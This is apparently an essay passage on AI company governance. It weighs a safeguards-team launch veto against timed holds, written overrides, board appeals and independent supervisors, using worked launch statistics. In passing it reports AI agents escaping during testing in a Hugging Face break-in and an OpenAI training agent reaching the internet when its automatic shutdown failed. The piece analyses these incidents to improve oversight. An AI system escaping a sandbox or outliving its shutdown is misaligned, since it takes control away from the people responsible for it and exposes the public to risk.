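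Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. So a chief executive can safely check whether a classifier has reached an agreed score. But the open-ended search for dangers nobody has thought of suffers if the people doing it have no influence.

When a project will soon be out of date, the boss in the model investigates only briefly and is more likely to approve whatever the subordinate suggests. A safeguards lead with a veto is in the same position if the company has announced a launch for the end of the week.

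### The case against a safeguards veto

One of the best objections comes from the same model. When a subordinate's interests differ sharply from his boss's, he tells her less if she can overrule him. If the safeguards team could veto a launch, the training team might keep quiet about a worrying early result, and the safeguards team would then lose some of the evidence it needs.

The veto could also make the company too cautious, because a team that answers only for bad launches will probably become stricter. Suppose the safeguards team approves only 60% of sound launches and 10% of unsound ones, while the training team's standards stay the same. The company then makes 6 unsound launches instead of 18, but it stops 368 sound ones instead of 152. It stops 18 more sound launches for each additional unsound one it prevents. That may be justified for a model that could help kill thousands of people,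 but it would make no sense for most updates.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as well, because after a bad launch each team can point to the other's signature.

A second veto also lets teams bargain over approval. A team whose approval is required can ask for more engineers before giving it, even if those engineers have nothing to do with the model. The training team can offer to delay the next release in exchange for approval of this one. The two sides may also settle on what Rogers and Blenko call a "lowest-common-denominator compromise", such as a limited release that neither thinks is a good idea. The result then depends partly on which side can hold out longer.

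These objections are serious, but they apply most strongly to a veto that has no time limit and that its holder doesn't have to explain. A company can give its safeguards team a good deal of power without giving it that kind of veto.

### Holds, overrides and appeals

A hold with a deadline avoids much of the excess caution. The training team approves 114 launches that the safeguards team refuses. Instead of blocking these permanently, the safeguards lead could hold each one for two weeks while a third group runs new tests. If that group has the same error rates as the other teams and its mistakes are independent of theirs, it will clear about 65 of the 72 sound launches and 13 of the 42 unsound ones.

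With the hold, the company would make about 31 unsound launches and stop 87 sound ones, compared with 18 and 152 under the full veto. The hold achieves 70% of the veto's reduction in unsound launches and permanently stops a tenth as many additional sound ones, but it delays all 114 disputed launches. Ignoring the harm from delay, the full veto is better only if an unsound launch does more than 5.1 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a sound one. That is probably true for the most dangerous models, so the full veto is still better for them.

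A deadline also weakens the safeguards team's bargaining position, since it can't hold out indefinitely. But the training team could wait for the hold to expire, so the company has to decide what happens if the dispute is still unsettled by then. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring every reviewer's approval selects the same projects as letting any reviewer veto, provided that coordinating takes no time or effort. In a real company, if a reviewer doesn't answer, the approval rule blocks the launch and the veto rule allows it. A dangerous model should not launch until every reviewer has answered.

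A written override makes it clearer who is responsible. The chief executive can overrule the safeguards lead, but must first sign a statement of the reasons and send it to the directors before the launch. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the decision but has strong reasons not to. The boss then steps in only when a lot is at stake, so the subordinate still has good reason to investigate. A written override could have much the same effect if it embarrasses the chief executive, but not if nobody reads the statement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing every override with the name of the person responsible, while keeping objectors' names private so that junior staff can object safely.

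The safeguards lead could also appeal to the board, which Fama and Jensen call the top-level "court of appeals" for a company's managers. They expected a board to seek information from people below the top managers, and to protect the managers who sit on it by requiring its consent to dismiss them. A company could also require the board's consent to dismiss the safeguards lead.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes another route to the directors. Internal auditors report directly to the board and are separate from the staff who make decisions and the staff who manage risk. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust those reports. Auditors could find out whether the safeguards team usually gets the final model in time to test it. But they would be too slow to settle a dispute three days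 before a launch, so the safeguards lead would still need a way to appeal directly to the board, with the launch on hold until it replies.

### Giving the power to stop to outsiders

All these designs leave the final decision inside the company. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes that each AI company have a supervisor who can stop any action on a short, published list, including releasing a model above a stated capability level and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. An independent body would pay the supervisors from a common fund financed by the companies. Supervisors would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Disputes would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

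Every important decision would also have a named owner, which addresses much of the worry about blurred responsibility. But people who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by turning away the sickest. The proposal therefore has reviewers judge how the owner handled the evidence and the warnings, rather than the launch's outcome. An independent observer would have to watch any test of a company's power to stop, and a company that had neither used nor tested that power would have to disclose this. When an agent in training at OpenAI reached the internet on 20 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the automatic shutdown failed. A realistic drill might have exposed the fault earlier.

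The supervisor would have something close to a launch veto, but would depend on the company for access and often for the expertise to interpret what they saw. If the supervisor therefore copied the company's conclusions half the time, the veto would lose half its value, as in the earlier calculation. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that this dependence would remain, and that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They think lasting oversight will need legislation.

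The evidence for the proposal is weaker than the reasoning. The authors collected fifty older safeguards, from juries to product recalls, and classified the examples themselves. They write that one "no-go" holds a rocket launch, but NASA launched STS-121 despite two. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The most useful part of the proposal may be publishing who can stop each kind of decision, who can override them, and who must hear about an override, which a company could do alone within weeks.

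An earlier proposal would put the independent decision before a company's own staff start using a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended two new groups. An Internal Deployment Team would test each highly advanced model, restrict access to it and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, made up of outside experts or government officials, would then decide which staff, if any, could use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access, for example, and the sales department little or none.

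This would move an independent decision to an earlier stage, where OpenAI has not said who approves a model. It would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during testing, before any such board would have received a report. The proposed team also has a conflict of interest that Fama and Jensen would recognise, since it would both apply the restrictions and report to the board on the protections. The board could consult other experts if it was unsure, but it might have no reason to doubt an incomplete report.

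The board would formally have a veto over staff use of a model. Stix and colleagues concede in a footnote that an outside board may not be reliable if others can disband or overrule it, citing what happened to OpenAI's previous board. A company could reduce that risk by appointing members for fixed terms and ruling that no change to the board's powers applies to a model already under review.
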